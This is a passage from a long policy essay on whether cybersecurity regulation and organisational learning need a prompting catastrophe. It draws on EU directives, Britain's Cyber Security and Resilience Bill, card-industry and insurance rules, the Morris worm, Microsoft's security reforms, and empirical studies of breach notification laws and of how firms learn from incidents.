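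Experts and auditors had also known about many of the problems before the outage. *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* (CBS News, 2026) describes repeated audits that criticised delays and contracts awarded without competition. *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reports warnings from the preceding months that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination. According to *Scrutiny of FAA intensifies after communications meltdown leads to nationwide grounding* (Funk, 2026), passengers had largely missed isolated faults. The outage gave politicians a reason to read the old warnings, even if it taught specialists little about the general danger.

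Funk also notes that the administration had focused on aviation safety since a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. If the pressure to modernise quickly contributed to the mistake in Arkansas, then that catastrophe helped cause a later failure. This is speculation, because the causes are still disputed. Bedford describes a faulty line and a technician who forced a change, while L3Harris cites two incompatible types of router and a recent switch from copper to fibre.

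L3Harris's logs might settle the matter, but Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the company had refused to hand them over. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor. Microsoft, which controlled its own servers and records, published a detailed explanation of its outage within eight days.

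## Has cybersecurity regulation come without a prompting incident?

Most American and Australian cyber laws followed a well-known incident within months or a few years. The European Union has passed three broad cybersecurity laws since 2016, and no single attack explains any of them. Card companies and insurers have also imposed security rules on many businesses without a scandal prompting them. The European and industry cases count against the claim that governments and industries need a visible catastrophe before they act.

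### The European Union's three laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed all three laws. The European Parliament and the national governments then amended and adopted them.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Who must comply | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network security directive | February 2013 | July 2016 | Essential services such as energy, transport and hospitals; some online services | Manage security risks, report serious incidents | Replaced in October 2024 |
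| Second network security directive | December 2020 | December 2022 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | The same, with a first warning within 24 hours and fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2022 | October 2024 | Makers of software and connected devices | Design products securely, supply updates, report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Partly in force |

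The European Commission had called for better network security since 2001, but for a decade it relied mainly on strategies and action plans that governments could ignore. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) concluded that this "purely voluntary approach" did not protect Europe well enough. Governments had not carried out most of the measures the Commission had asked them to complete by 2012. Telecommunications companies already had to manage security risks and report serious incidents, so the Commission proposed extending these duties to other sectors. This was instrumental learning, because the Commission changed its tools after finding the old ones had failed.

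Much of the European Commission's case was about trade, since the EU treaties let it harmonise national laws to keep the single market working. In its *Impact Assessment* (2013), the Commission warned that a company operating across Europe might have to repeat the same compliance work up to 27 times, once for each member country. It also called security an externality that the market would undersupply.

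The evidence behind the proposal was fairly thin. Two-thirds of those who answered a public consultation favoured a duty to manage security risks, but only 179 people and organisations replied, nearly half of them private individuals. The assessment also cited an American breach notification act of 2012 as existing law, although Congress never passed it.

The Commission based the second directive on its review of the first. Countries had applied the rules so differently that some left out major hospitals while others covered almost every healthcare provider. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission argued that many products had known flaws and received irregular updates, and that buyers could not tell which were secure.

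The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act will apply from 11 December 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support, though they need not search those products for such flaws.

These laws impose large costs on companies, and James Q. Wilson thought such laws would normally require a scandal to pass. The EU's institutions make them easier to pass without one. The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU laws, and its officials do not stand for election. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone pointed out that the EU has a small budget, so regulation is its main way of influencing policy, and the regulated firms pay most of the cost. Large firms may also prefer one European rule to 27 national ones.

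Lawmaking without public alarm was slow, however. The first directive took almost three and a half years to pass, and the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member countries for missing the October 2024 deadline to put the second into national law.

### Fifty years of American and European policy

Ido Sivan-Sevilla examined a much longer period. Sivan-Sevilla (2019), in *Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks*, combined three studies:

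- **National security and privacy in the United States.** He analysed 63 federal policies from 1968 to 2018 and found that the government had eroded privacy for the sake of national security.
- **How American policies describe cyber risks.** He coded 463 key sentences from 30 federal policies adopted between 1996 and 2018. The measures in these policies were only loosely connected to their alarming descriptions of the problem, and they relied on decision-making structures that officials had set up early on.
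- **Security certification in the EU.** He used 40 documents and 18 interviews to trace two decades of change. Public authorities gave private certifiers a larger role but also took more control over them, amid conflicts between the EU and its member states.

Sivan-Sevilla concluded that policy had stagnated while threats kept changing, and that old institutions shaped how governments carried out new ideas. If alarm determined what governments do, more frightening descriptions of threats should have come with different measures.

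His findings don't rule out a role for incidents. An attack could determine when a policy passes while existing institutions determine what it contains, as often happened with engineering disasters. The comparison between the United States and the EU is also uneven, because the European part covers only certification.

### Card companies and insurers

In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It requires businesses that handle card payments to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, test their systems regularly and never keep a card's security code after a payment goes through. The most famous card breaches, such as the one at TJX, became public later.

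The card companies enforce the standard through contracts that require banks to make shops comply, and they can penalise a bank if a shop doesn't. The bank usually passes the cost on to the shop, which can ultimately lose the right to accept cards. American retailers complained that card companies were shifting the burden of fraud on to them, but few shops can afford to refuse cards.

Like the Hartford boiler insurers, the card companies see thousands of small losses as one large total. This gives them a reason to act on diffuse harm that the public ignores, since a cardholder who gets her money back may forget about the fraud.

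Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9 percent of the organisations it checked in 2019 were fully compliant. Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee security. Target, an American retailer, was certified as compliant in September 2013, and a few months later hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it.

Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose. According to the rating agency Fitch, claims and related legal costs took up about 73 percent of premiums on stand-alone American cyber policies in 2020, up from an average of 42 percent over the previous five years. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices had risen 130 percent in a year by the end of 2021. Many insurers also began to refuse customers who didn't use multi-factor authentication.

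These conditions can have legal force. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack on the company, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

The card companies and the insurers acted to reduce their own losses and didn't need a famous incident to prompt them. The card standard protects card numbers, and insurers worry about claims from the companies they cover. Neither group has much reason to care if a thief uses a password leaked by a shop to break into a customer's email. Competition can also lead insurers to relax their conditions when claims fall.

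### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In 2012 Britain told the European Commission that it preferred voluntary cooperation to mandatory rules, and that compulsory reporting might discourage organisations that already worked well with the authorities. As an EU member, it still had to adopt the first directive, and did so in 2018.

The British government now wants to extend those rules to large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and suppliers that essential services depend on. Organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. At present they need to report an incident only once it has seriously disrupted a service. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that some providers would also have to warn customers likely to be harmed.

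The government introduced the bill in November 2025. It reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 24 November the House of Commons rejected one of the Lords' amendments by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, so it was not yet law.

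Ministers cited many incidents. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, opened the Commons debate with the ransomware attack on Synnovis, the laboratory company. He also mentioned a breach at a Ministry of Defence contractor and the 2025 attacks on the retailer Marks & Spencer and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. He cited statistics too, including 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 a year earlier.

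The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the opposition in the Lords, instead said that many of the reforms came from a review by the previous government, which had launched a consultation in 2022. That was before the attacks on Synnovis, Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover.

Some of the named attacks are also a poor match for the bill's provisions. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, one MP said that retail was outside the bill's direct scope and that the bill would not have prevented the attacks on Marks & Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover. The claim about Marks & Spencer is probably too strong. The minister in the Lords said that the attackers had tricked an outside IT provider, and the bill would regulate larger providers of this kind.

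### Telling a cause from an illustration

Earlier incidents may have influenced even these examples. The Commission's 2013 assessment cited the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which blocked government and banking websites, and the break-in at DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate company. The Commission also cited WannaCry when it proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. But lawmakers can cite an attack because it changed their minds or because it helps them argue for a proposal they already had.

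If an incident caused a rule, one would expect to find some of the following:

- The provision was missing from earlier drafts and appeared after the incident.
- It would have prevented the incident or reduced the harm.
- Opponents gave way or votes changed after the incident.
- Similar places that the incident didn't affect were slower to adopt the rule.

If politicians keep changing the examples they cite for a provision while the provision stays the same, the examples probably illustrate it and did not cause it. By these tests, the 1937 poisonings caused the American elixir clause, while the payroll breach helped California's notification bill pass but did not supply its main idea.

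The attacks on Estonia can reasonably be considered a partial cause of the binding duties that the European Commission later proposed. The Commission issued its action plan for critical networks two years after the attacks, and ministers discussed it at a conference in Tallinn, Estonia. Better cooperation between national response teams would also have helped during the attacks. But the Commission had been working on network security since 2001, and it proposed binding duties only after finding the results of the voluntary plan disappointing.

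DigiNotar is a better match for the reporting duty as a prompting incident, because the company kept quiet about its break-in while fraudulent certificates circulated. The Dutch government then began preparing its own reporting law. The Commission cited this and similar national plans to argue for a common European rule. Differing state rules had similarly led to the uniform American boiler code. However, the final directive exempted certificate companies like DigiNotar, because a separate 2014 EU law already required them to report breaches.

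WannaCry looks more like an illustration than a cause of the Cyber Resilience Act. It happened five years before the Commission proposed the Act, and a law that makes manufacturers supply updates would not have made hospitals install the patch they already had. WannaCry can't explain Britain's 2018 rules either, although it hit British hospitals the year before, because the EU had obliged Britain to adopt them before the attack.

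A regulation that closely follows an incident was not necessarily prompted by it. The Commission proposed the second directive on 16 December 2020, three days after FireEye revealed the SolarWinds hack, but it had consulted the public that summer and could not have written the proposal in three days.

A proposed amendment to the British bill may be an exception to the pattern of attaching new examples to old proposals. In July 2026 the Earl of Effingham complained that the bill did not mention AI. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A late addition like this is more likely than an old proposal to be a response to recent events, though it may equally have been prompted by the opposition's criticism.

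It is harder to dispute the weaker reply that nobody would have written these laws without cyberattacks, and that the accumulation of incidents probably persuaded officials that voluntary measures were failing. But that means governments can learn from statistics and repeated smaller failures, which contradicts the claim that they need a catastrophe to learn. The EU laws therefore show that broad rules can come without a catastrophe, though it is less clear how much these laws have reduced harm.

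### The case for voluntary security

Some critics think that governments should not regulate diffuse cyber harm. Rosenzweig (2012) argued in *Cybersecurity Regulation* that theft and espionage do not justify a regulatory system, however common they are. He reasoned that victims already have good reasons to protect themselves, and that nobody would answer street crime by requiring people to put bars on their windows. He thought that only the risk of a catastrophe could justify regulation, and that this risk was very small.

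Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, argues that if most cyber harm is moderate and its victims can deal with it, the lack of strict rules is a sensible choice, not the failure to learn that critics usually allege. A later attack partly supports his view of the danger. In 2015, hackers cut power to nearly a quarter of a million people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours.

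Rosenzweig's comparison with locks works less well for leaked passwords. A homeowner with a weak lock mainly risks her own property, while a shop with weak security also puts its customers at risk. He expected commercial liability to correct this where companies are responsible for their customers' losses, but customers usually can't show which company leaked the password.

Other economists doubt that regulators know enough to set good rules. Companies can compare the cost of a security measure with its benefits and adjust quickly, whereas a regulator may keep a bad rule because it doesn't bear the inconvenience. In 2010, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley compared the password rules of 75 websites. Government and university sites often had stricter rules than Amazon and PayPal, which had more to protect but would lose sales if customers couldn't log in. The large companies relied more on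 other defences, such as detecting fraud.

Detailed rules can also direct effort towards paperwork, and they burden small firms most, which can't spread the cost over many customers. American healthcare, often cited as a warning because it has federal security rules and reports many breaches, is weak evidence against such rules. Hospitals must report breaches that other businesses could keep quiet, and criminals find medical records valuable.

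The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, often before they have a patch. Security researchers fear that a collection of these reports would attract hackers. Even a spy agency can lose this kind of information, as the NSA did when the hacking tool behind WannaCry was stolen. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted rules on when a national response team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. A delay limits how widely the details spread, but the first team still holds them.

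Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme shows both the promise and the limits of leaving security to companies. It offers a voluntary, government-backed certificate for basic protections such as access controls and prompt updates. The government says certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, though part of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. But few organisations use the scheme. An MP told the Commons that it had issued only about 33,000 certificates in 2024, in a country with more than a million employers.

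## Do firms and engineers learn when the public is not watching?

Few British companies have asked for a Cyber Essentials certificate, but a certificate is only one sign that a company takes security seriously. Engineers have often changed how they work after failures that led to no new law. The first well-known case happened when the internet connected only about 60,000 computers.

### The Morris worm

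On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It guessed weak passwords, used a debugging feature that many administrators had left on in their mail software, and exploited a flaw in finger, a program that showed who was logged in.

The flaw in finger was a buffer overflow. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, which held the address of the next instruction, and the computer then ran the worm's code instead of the program's.

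Morris apparently did not intend to do damage. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it stayed anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. Computers filled up with copies and became very slow. The usual estimate of about 6,000 infected machines was little more than a guess.

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed the worm and wrote fixes within about a day. Many sites didn't receive the fixes in time because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, which administrators could call at any hour and which passed on warnings. Other countries and many companies later copied it. This was organisational learning, and it didn't require Congress to pass a law. The team addressed a weakness that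 the worm had exposed, and it kept operating after the worm had faded from memory.

Engineers were much slower to deal with buffer overflows. They repaired finger, but the function that had caused its flaw stayed in the C programming language's standard until 2011. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors, which include buffer overflows, had fallen from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent. It had started writing most new code in languages that prevent such errors. Safer languages had existed for decades, but they often made programs slower, and few people wanted to rewrite old code that worked.

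### Code Red, Nimda and Microsoft

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red exploited another buffer overflow, in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but the worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September and spread by several routes, including backdoors left by a relative of Code Red. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

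Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to all employees in January 2002 that security had to come before new features whenever the two conflicted. He called the policy Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched old code for flaws.

Two years later it required a new development process for most of its products. Before writing a program, a team had to list the ways someone could attack it. Programmers had to avoid certain risky functions, and testers checked whether programs broke when fed large amounts of malformed input. A separate security team reviewed each product before release.

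Some of the changes closely matched the failures. Windows 2000 Server had installed the web server automatically, so many victims of Code Red didn't know they were running one. The next version, Windows Server 2003, installed it only if the customer asked for it.

Microsoft counted 119 security flaws that became public in the first year of Windows XP, which came out in 2001. It counted 66 for Windows Vista, the first version it developed entirely under the new process. A company's count of its own flaws deserves some suspicion, but more people were looking for flaws by 2007, so the real improvement may have been larger.

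The Blaster worm of August 2003 is a more independent check. It exploited a flaw in Windows Server 2003 and older versions of Windows that the developers had missed in their review. But they had added a safeguard to Server 2003 that detected the buffer overflow and shut down the affected program, so Blaster could not take over those machines as it did machines running older versions.

The Code Red and Nimda worms were in the news, so the public was watching when Microsoft learned from them. But Microsoft worried mainly about losing customers, and no regulator told it what to do. The lesson did not fully last. In 2024 a federal review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email.

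### Do notification laws teach firms?

Customers could see the effects of Code Red, but a company can keep the theft of a database secret. The laws that American states copied from California after 2002 were supposed to end that secrecy, so that customers could protect themselves and firms would have a reason to improve.

States adopted these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could test whether identity theft complaints in a state fell relative to the others once its law took effect. They used complaints made to the FTC from every state for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, and changes in factors such as income and unemployment.

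Romanosky and his colleagues estimated a fall of 5.7 percent in their working paper, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 9.8 percent, and 6.1 percent in the version published in 2011. An earlier draft, which Schneier discussed in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, used data up to 2007 and found a fall of only 2 percent, so the result is sensitive to the years and methods used.

The paper describes this as a fall in identity theft that results from breaches, but the complaints cover all identity theft. It cites an estimate that up to 30 percent of known cases come from breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, they must have prevented about a fifth of them (5.7 ÷ 30 = 19 percent). That is a surprisingly large effect for letters that many people ignore. Fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring.

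The effect of a notification law also seems to depend on its details. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose complaints had followed a similar path before the law changed. Requiring firms to tell customers reduced complaints by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring them to tell a state regulator as well reduced complaints by about 10 percent, as did extending the duty to encrypted data.

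Laws requiring firms to announce even low-risk breaches were associated with 5 percent more complaints. Kesari calls such laws counterproductive, but the extra notices may only have prompted more people to check their accounts and complain.

Identity theft can fall because customers freeze their credit, even if firms learn nothing. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, studied the firms directly. When a browser requests a page, the web server usually replies with the name and version of its software, and the Internet Archive has stored these replies. Murciano-Goroff used them to measure the age of the server software at 213,810 companies, and compared companies based in California with those elsewhere before and after California's disclosure law.

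The law made the Californian companies' software about ten days (0.33 months) newer. Software on the thousand most popular websites became about a month newer. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the law also covered companies in other states if they had Californian customers. But even a month is modest, since the software was typically well over a year old.

Firms responded more where the law offered them a specific reward. Murciano-Goroff cites Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2011), who found that hospitals encrypted more data in states that exempted encrypted data from notification. They found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, partly because encryption does not stop dishonest employees who have access to the data.

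Researchers disagree on whether state breach notification laws made breaches rarer. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in breaches, especially at firms that depend on sensitive customer data. It also found that firms under these laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weak IT controls. Neither study could measure unreported breaches, and notification laws change how many breaches firms report.

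There is more agreement that firms changed internally. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder) found that firms were more likely to increase their security investment after the laws. In a study excerpted in Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, seven security officers said in interviews that having to notify people led organisations to adopt stronger standards. News of a breach elsewhere also started conversations about whether the same could happen to them. Seven is a very small sample, and security officers have an interest in describing such laws as useful.

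Many organisations leave known security flaws unfixed. In *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that about 57 percent used versions with severe known flaws. They also found that news of a severe flaw did not lead every organisation to update, and that the cost and difficulty of an update affected whether organisations installed it.

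Even the Equifax breach did not lead every company to avoid the software flaw behind it. Fortune (2018) reported that companies were still downloading vulnerable versions long afterwards. Some may have repaired the code themselves or never used it in a product, but according to Fortune, most were probably just careless.

### Customers and shareholders

Notification laws are supposed to work partly by making firms fear losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers leave after a breach, using the theft of 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. The theft became public in September 2014, and the study used one large bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 stores over 20 weeks.

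Angry customers can switch easily only if there is another shop nearby. Hydari and colleagues therefore compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers had punished Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. The researchers found no such difference.

The result for sales is less conclusive than the result for visits, because its margin of error leaves room for a fall of up to about 16 percent, while the data on visits rule out a fall of more than about 5 percent. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer where customers did spend less through the channel that hackers had breached, but the effect faded and some customers only moved to the retailer's other channels.

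Shareholders could teach a firm the same lesson. To measure their reaction, researchers calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual change in the share price − change expected from the movement of the whole market

If a company's shares fall 2 percent on a day when researchers would have expected them to fall 1.5 percent, the abnormal return is −0.5 percent. Researchers average the abnormal returns over many breaches so that the effects of other news about each company mostly cancel out.

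*The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures* (D'Arcy and Basoglu, 2022) cites a review in which 20 of 28 studies found a significant fall in a firm's share price after a cyber incident. But the falls are usually small. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found an average fall of less than 0.3 percent in the days around the announcement.

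Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found a larger average fall in share prices, 0.89 percent, for incidents from 2012 to 2022. They also showed that earlier studies had probably been too confident, because the share prices of similar companies move together and an incident makes prices more volatile. After correcting for this, they could no longer distinguish the overall fall from chance. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 percent, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2 percent.

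In *The Effect of Data Breaches on Share Prices*, McGarry (2022) found a significant average fall in share prices after breaches, but the result depended heavily on a handful of extreme cases. Equifax's shares, for instance, lost about a third of their value in little more than a week. The investors and analysts McGarry interviewed generally considered breaches immaterial to a financially sound company.

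A small fall in the share price after a breach gives managers little reason to change anything. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year. A fall of 0.3 percent would cost its shareholders $30 million, so avoiding that risk is worth only $1.5 million a year. The managers may not even notice the fall, because a company's shares often move by 1 or 2 percent on an ordinary day. If the price soon recovers, they may conclude that waiting works as well as fixing the problem.

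In California State University's *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, Richardson and colleagues quote Jason Spaltro, a security executive at Sony, who said in 2007, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." His reasoning is sound if the figures include everyone's losses. But a share price reflects only what investors expect the company itself to lose, so it may barely move even when customers lose a great deal. In 2014, hackers destroyed much of Sony Pictures' computer network. This suggests that a company can also underestimate its own losses, although one bad outcome can't prove that it spent too little.

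Companies often learn mainly from their own breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022) cites earlier findings that firms invest in security mostly after an incident, if at all, although investing beforehand is cheaper and works better.

D'Arcy and Basoglu found something similar in what listed companies told investors between 2005 and 2018. A company that had suffered a breach disclosed more about its security when more people were searching for it on Google, and it increased its disclosure more after an attack from outside than after a breach by its own staff. When only its competitors had suffered breaches, it tended to disclose less. Disclosing less doesn't prove that a company learned nothing from its competitors' breaches, but it makes it harder for others to learn from that company.

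### What companies write down after an incident

To learn from a breach, a company has to find out how it happened and tell the people who can prevent the next one, but American law can discourage both. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe this problem in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with breaches.

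A company that expects lawsuits after a breach often has an outside lawyer hire the investigators. Legal privilege can then keep their findings out of court. But the protection is uncertain, so lawyers take further precautions. Some tell investigators not to recommend improvements, let only a few people at the company see the findings, or ask for no written report. As a result, the engineers who have to repair the network may never read an account of how the attackers got in.

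A court decision against the bank Capital One shows why lawyers are so cautious. A hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank in 2019, and customers sued. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give them its investigators' report. One reason was that the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it had uses besides the lawsuit. An organisation that wants to learn should share such a report widely, but doing so helped the customers who were suing the bank.

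Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods want the law to protect such findings even when no lawyer is in charge. That would remove the reason for avoiding written reports. It could also make it harder for customers to show that a company was careless, unless they can get the underlying facts another way.

Besides lawsuits, the way organisations review incidents can also limit what they learn. Clare Patterson, Jason Nurse and Virginia Franqueira reviewed earlier research in *Learning from cyber security incidents* (2023) and interviewed British security professionals for *"I don't think we're there yet"* (2024). They found that organisations did hold reviews after incidents, but tended to concentrate more on the immediate technical repair than on why the weakness had existed. Organisations also often did not check later whether anyone had acted on the lessons.

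Small incidents are particularly easy to neglect. In 2012 Atif Ahmad, Justin Hadgkiss and Anthonie Ruighaver published a case study of a large international bank whose security team followed the standard advice on handling incidents. The team reviewed the most damaging incidents and passed over near misses and minor incidents that might have taught it more. Staff inside an organisation see far more incidents than the public does, but their time is limited, so they too can focus on the dramatic ones.

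Engineers who run large online services have a stronger tradition of writing about their failures, and some companies publish these reports voluntarily. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) studied 13 of them from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. Most covered ordinary system failures. The reports listed 50 lessons, and 29 of them came with at least one planned action. The other 21 may have had plans recorded elsewhere or been general advice for the future.

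Firms may not carry out the actions they plan. One of the published reports described its finding as "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored". Sillito and Pope recount a lunch in 2018 at which engineers discussed a recent failure that had affected millions of users. The official report on that failure had concluded that "configuration is code", meaning that people should test changes to settings as carefully as changes to a program. The engineers could not agree on how the company should act on this conclusion, and changes to settings kept causing failures.

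Security teams also have reason to keep incident reports to themselves because a report may reveal how an organisation's network is built, which could help the next attacker. In *Incidents Are Meant for Learning, Not Repeating*, Alrimawi, Pasquale and colleagues (2019) describe this risk and propose software that replaces such details with general descriptions before anyone shares the report. They tested it only on two scenarios in smart buildings, so it is unclear how much a real organisation would learn from the edited reports.

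### Airlines, railways and coal mines

Other industries have much better records of accidents, and researchers have used those records to test whether companies learn from failure. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied airlines, Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) freight railways, and Peter Madsen (2009) coal mines. Madsen later studied airlines with Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016), who had run the experiments on near misses. Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee (2004) studied car recalls.

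| Study | Industry and period | What predicted fewer later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Haunschild and Sullivan | US airlines, 1983–1997 | Earlier accidents and incidents with varied causes |
| Baum and Dahlin | US freight railways, 1975–2001 | The railway's own experience, or that of others, depending on its safety record |
| Madsen | US coal mines, 1983–2006 | Disasters at the same mine and at others |
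| Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley | US airlines, 1990–2007 | Accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious |
| Haunschild and Rhee | Carmakers in the US, 1966–1999 | Voluntary recalls more than compulsory ones |

The clearest evidence on small failures comes from the 2016 airline study, which found that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which anyone could see that people might have died, but not after near misses without an obvious warning of danger. People can therefore learn from small failures, but only if they recognise them as failures. Most leaked passwords resemble the near misses without an obvious warning, because nothing happens at first.

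Haunschild and Sullivan also found that airlines searched more deeply for explanations when their accidents and incidents had varied causes. This helped mainly specialised airlines, while those with a broader business learned more from other companies' experience and from better technology. When all the failures seem to have the same cause, it is easy to settle for a simple explanation such as pilot error. A company whose breaches nearly all begin with a stolen password could likewise keep blaming careless employees.

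In Baum and Dahlin's study, railways compared their accident rates with a target based on their own past performance and that of other railways. They learned mostly from their own experience when they were close to the target, and more from other railways when they were doing much better or much worse. A company worried about its security has more trouble making that comparison and learning from others, because it usually doesn't know how often its competitors suffer breaches or why.

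The study of car recalls supports the idea that firms can learn without compulsion. Carmakers that recalled cars voluntarily had fewer compulsory recalls later, while carmakers learned less from compulsory recalls. Haunschild and Rhee thought that companies look harder for causes when they act by choice and become defensive when a regulator forces them. But better-run companies may also be more likely to act voluntarily, which would produce the same pattern.

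Accidents are partly bad luck, which complicates all these studies. A mine that has just had a terrible year will probably do better the next year, even if it changes nothing. The researchers allowed for differences between companies and for general trends, but they could not assign accidents at random. They also studied industries where authorities investigate serious accidents and publish the causes, so a company could learn from a competitor's accident without the competitor's help.

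### Attackers who adapt

When an airline replaces a part that tends to crack, the danger from that part is over, but attackers respond to software fixes. They can even use a patch to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Code Red appeared a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry two months after. A company that learns of a flaw and patches it can therefore put others in more danger if they are slow to update.

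Criminals also move to easier targets. British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs between 2004 and 2006, which made it much harder to use a copied card in a shop. Fraud using card numbers online or by telephone more than doubled, from about £150 million in 2004 to nearly £330 million in 2008. Online shopping was growing quickly at the time, so some of this increase would have happened anyway.

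Attackers also adapted to multi-factor authentication. Once companies began asking employees to approve each login on their phones, attackers with a stolen password started sending repeated requests until the employee approved one. A hacker got into Uber this way in 2022, after pretending to be from the company's IT department. But some defences are harder to get around. Google gave its employees physical security keys, which work only with the genuine website, and reported in 2018 that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017.

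Removing a whole type of flaw is therefore more useful than repairing one example of it. Still, individual repairs can add up. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously. They found that people reported flaws in its original code less and less often, which suggests that repairs were leaving fewer flaws to find. Software that changes faster may gain new flaws as quickly as it loses old ones.

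Because attackers adapt, learning is also hard to measure. The studies of airlines and mines could treat a falling accident rate as a sign of learning, but a company can improve its security and still lose more because attackers have improved faster. Reason Foundation counts more than 700 cybersecurity bills that American states passed over about a decade. Losses reported to the FBI from the states rose almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, to $10.9 billion. The rise doesn't show that the laws failed, since much of the money was lost to fraud that they didn't address, and losses might have been higher without the laws.

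The price attackers have to pay is sometimes a better measure. Zerodium, a company that bought secret flaws and resold them to governments, offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2019 it was offering $2 million for a method that needed no action by the phone's owner. Prices also depend on government demand, but the increase is consistent with phones having become harder to attack.

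## Can an investigation board do the work of a catastrophe?

Airlines and mining companies can learn from their competitors' accidents because public investigators find the causes and publish them. Since at least 2012, security researchers have proposed a similar incident review board for computer failures, which would investigate major failures and publish causes and recommendations without assigning legal blame. Such a board might let a whole industry learn from a failure that most people never noticed.

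### From a crash to a rule

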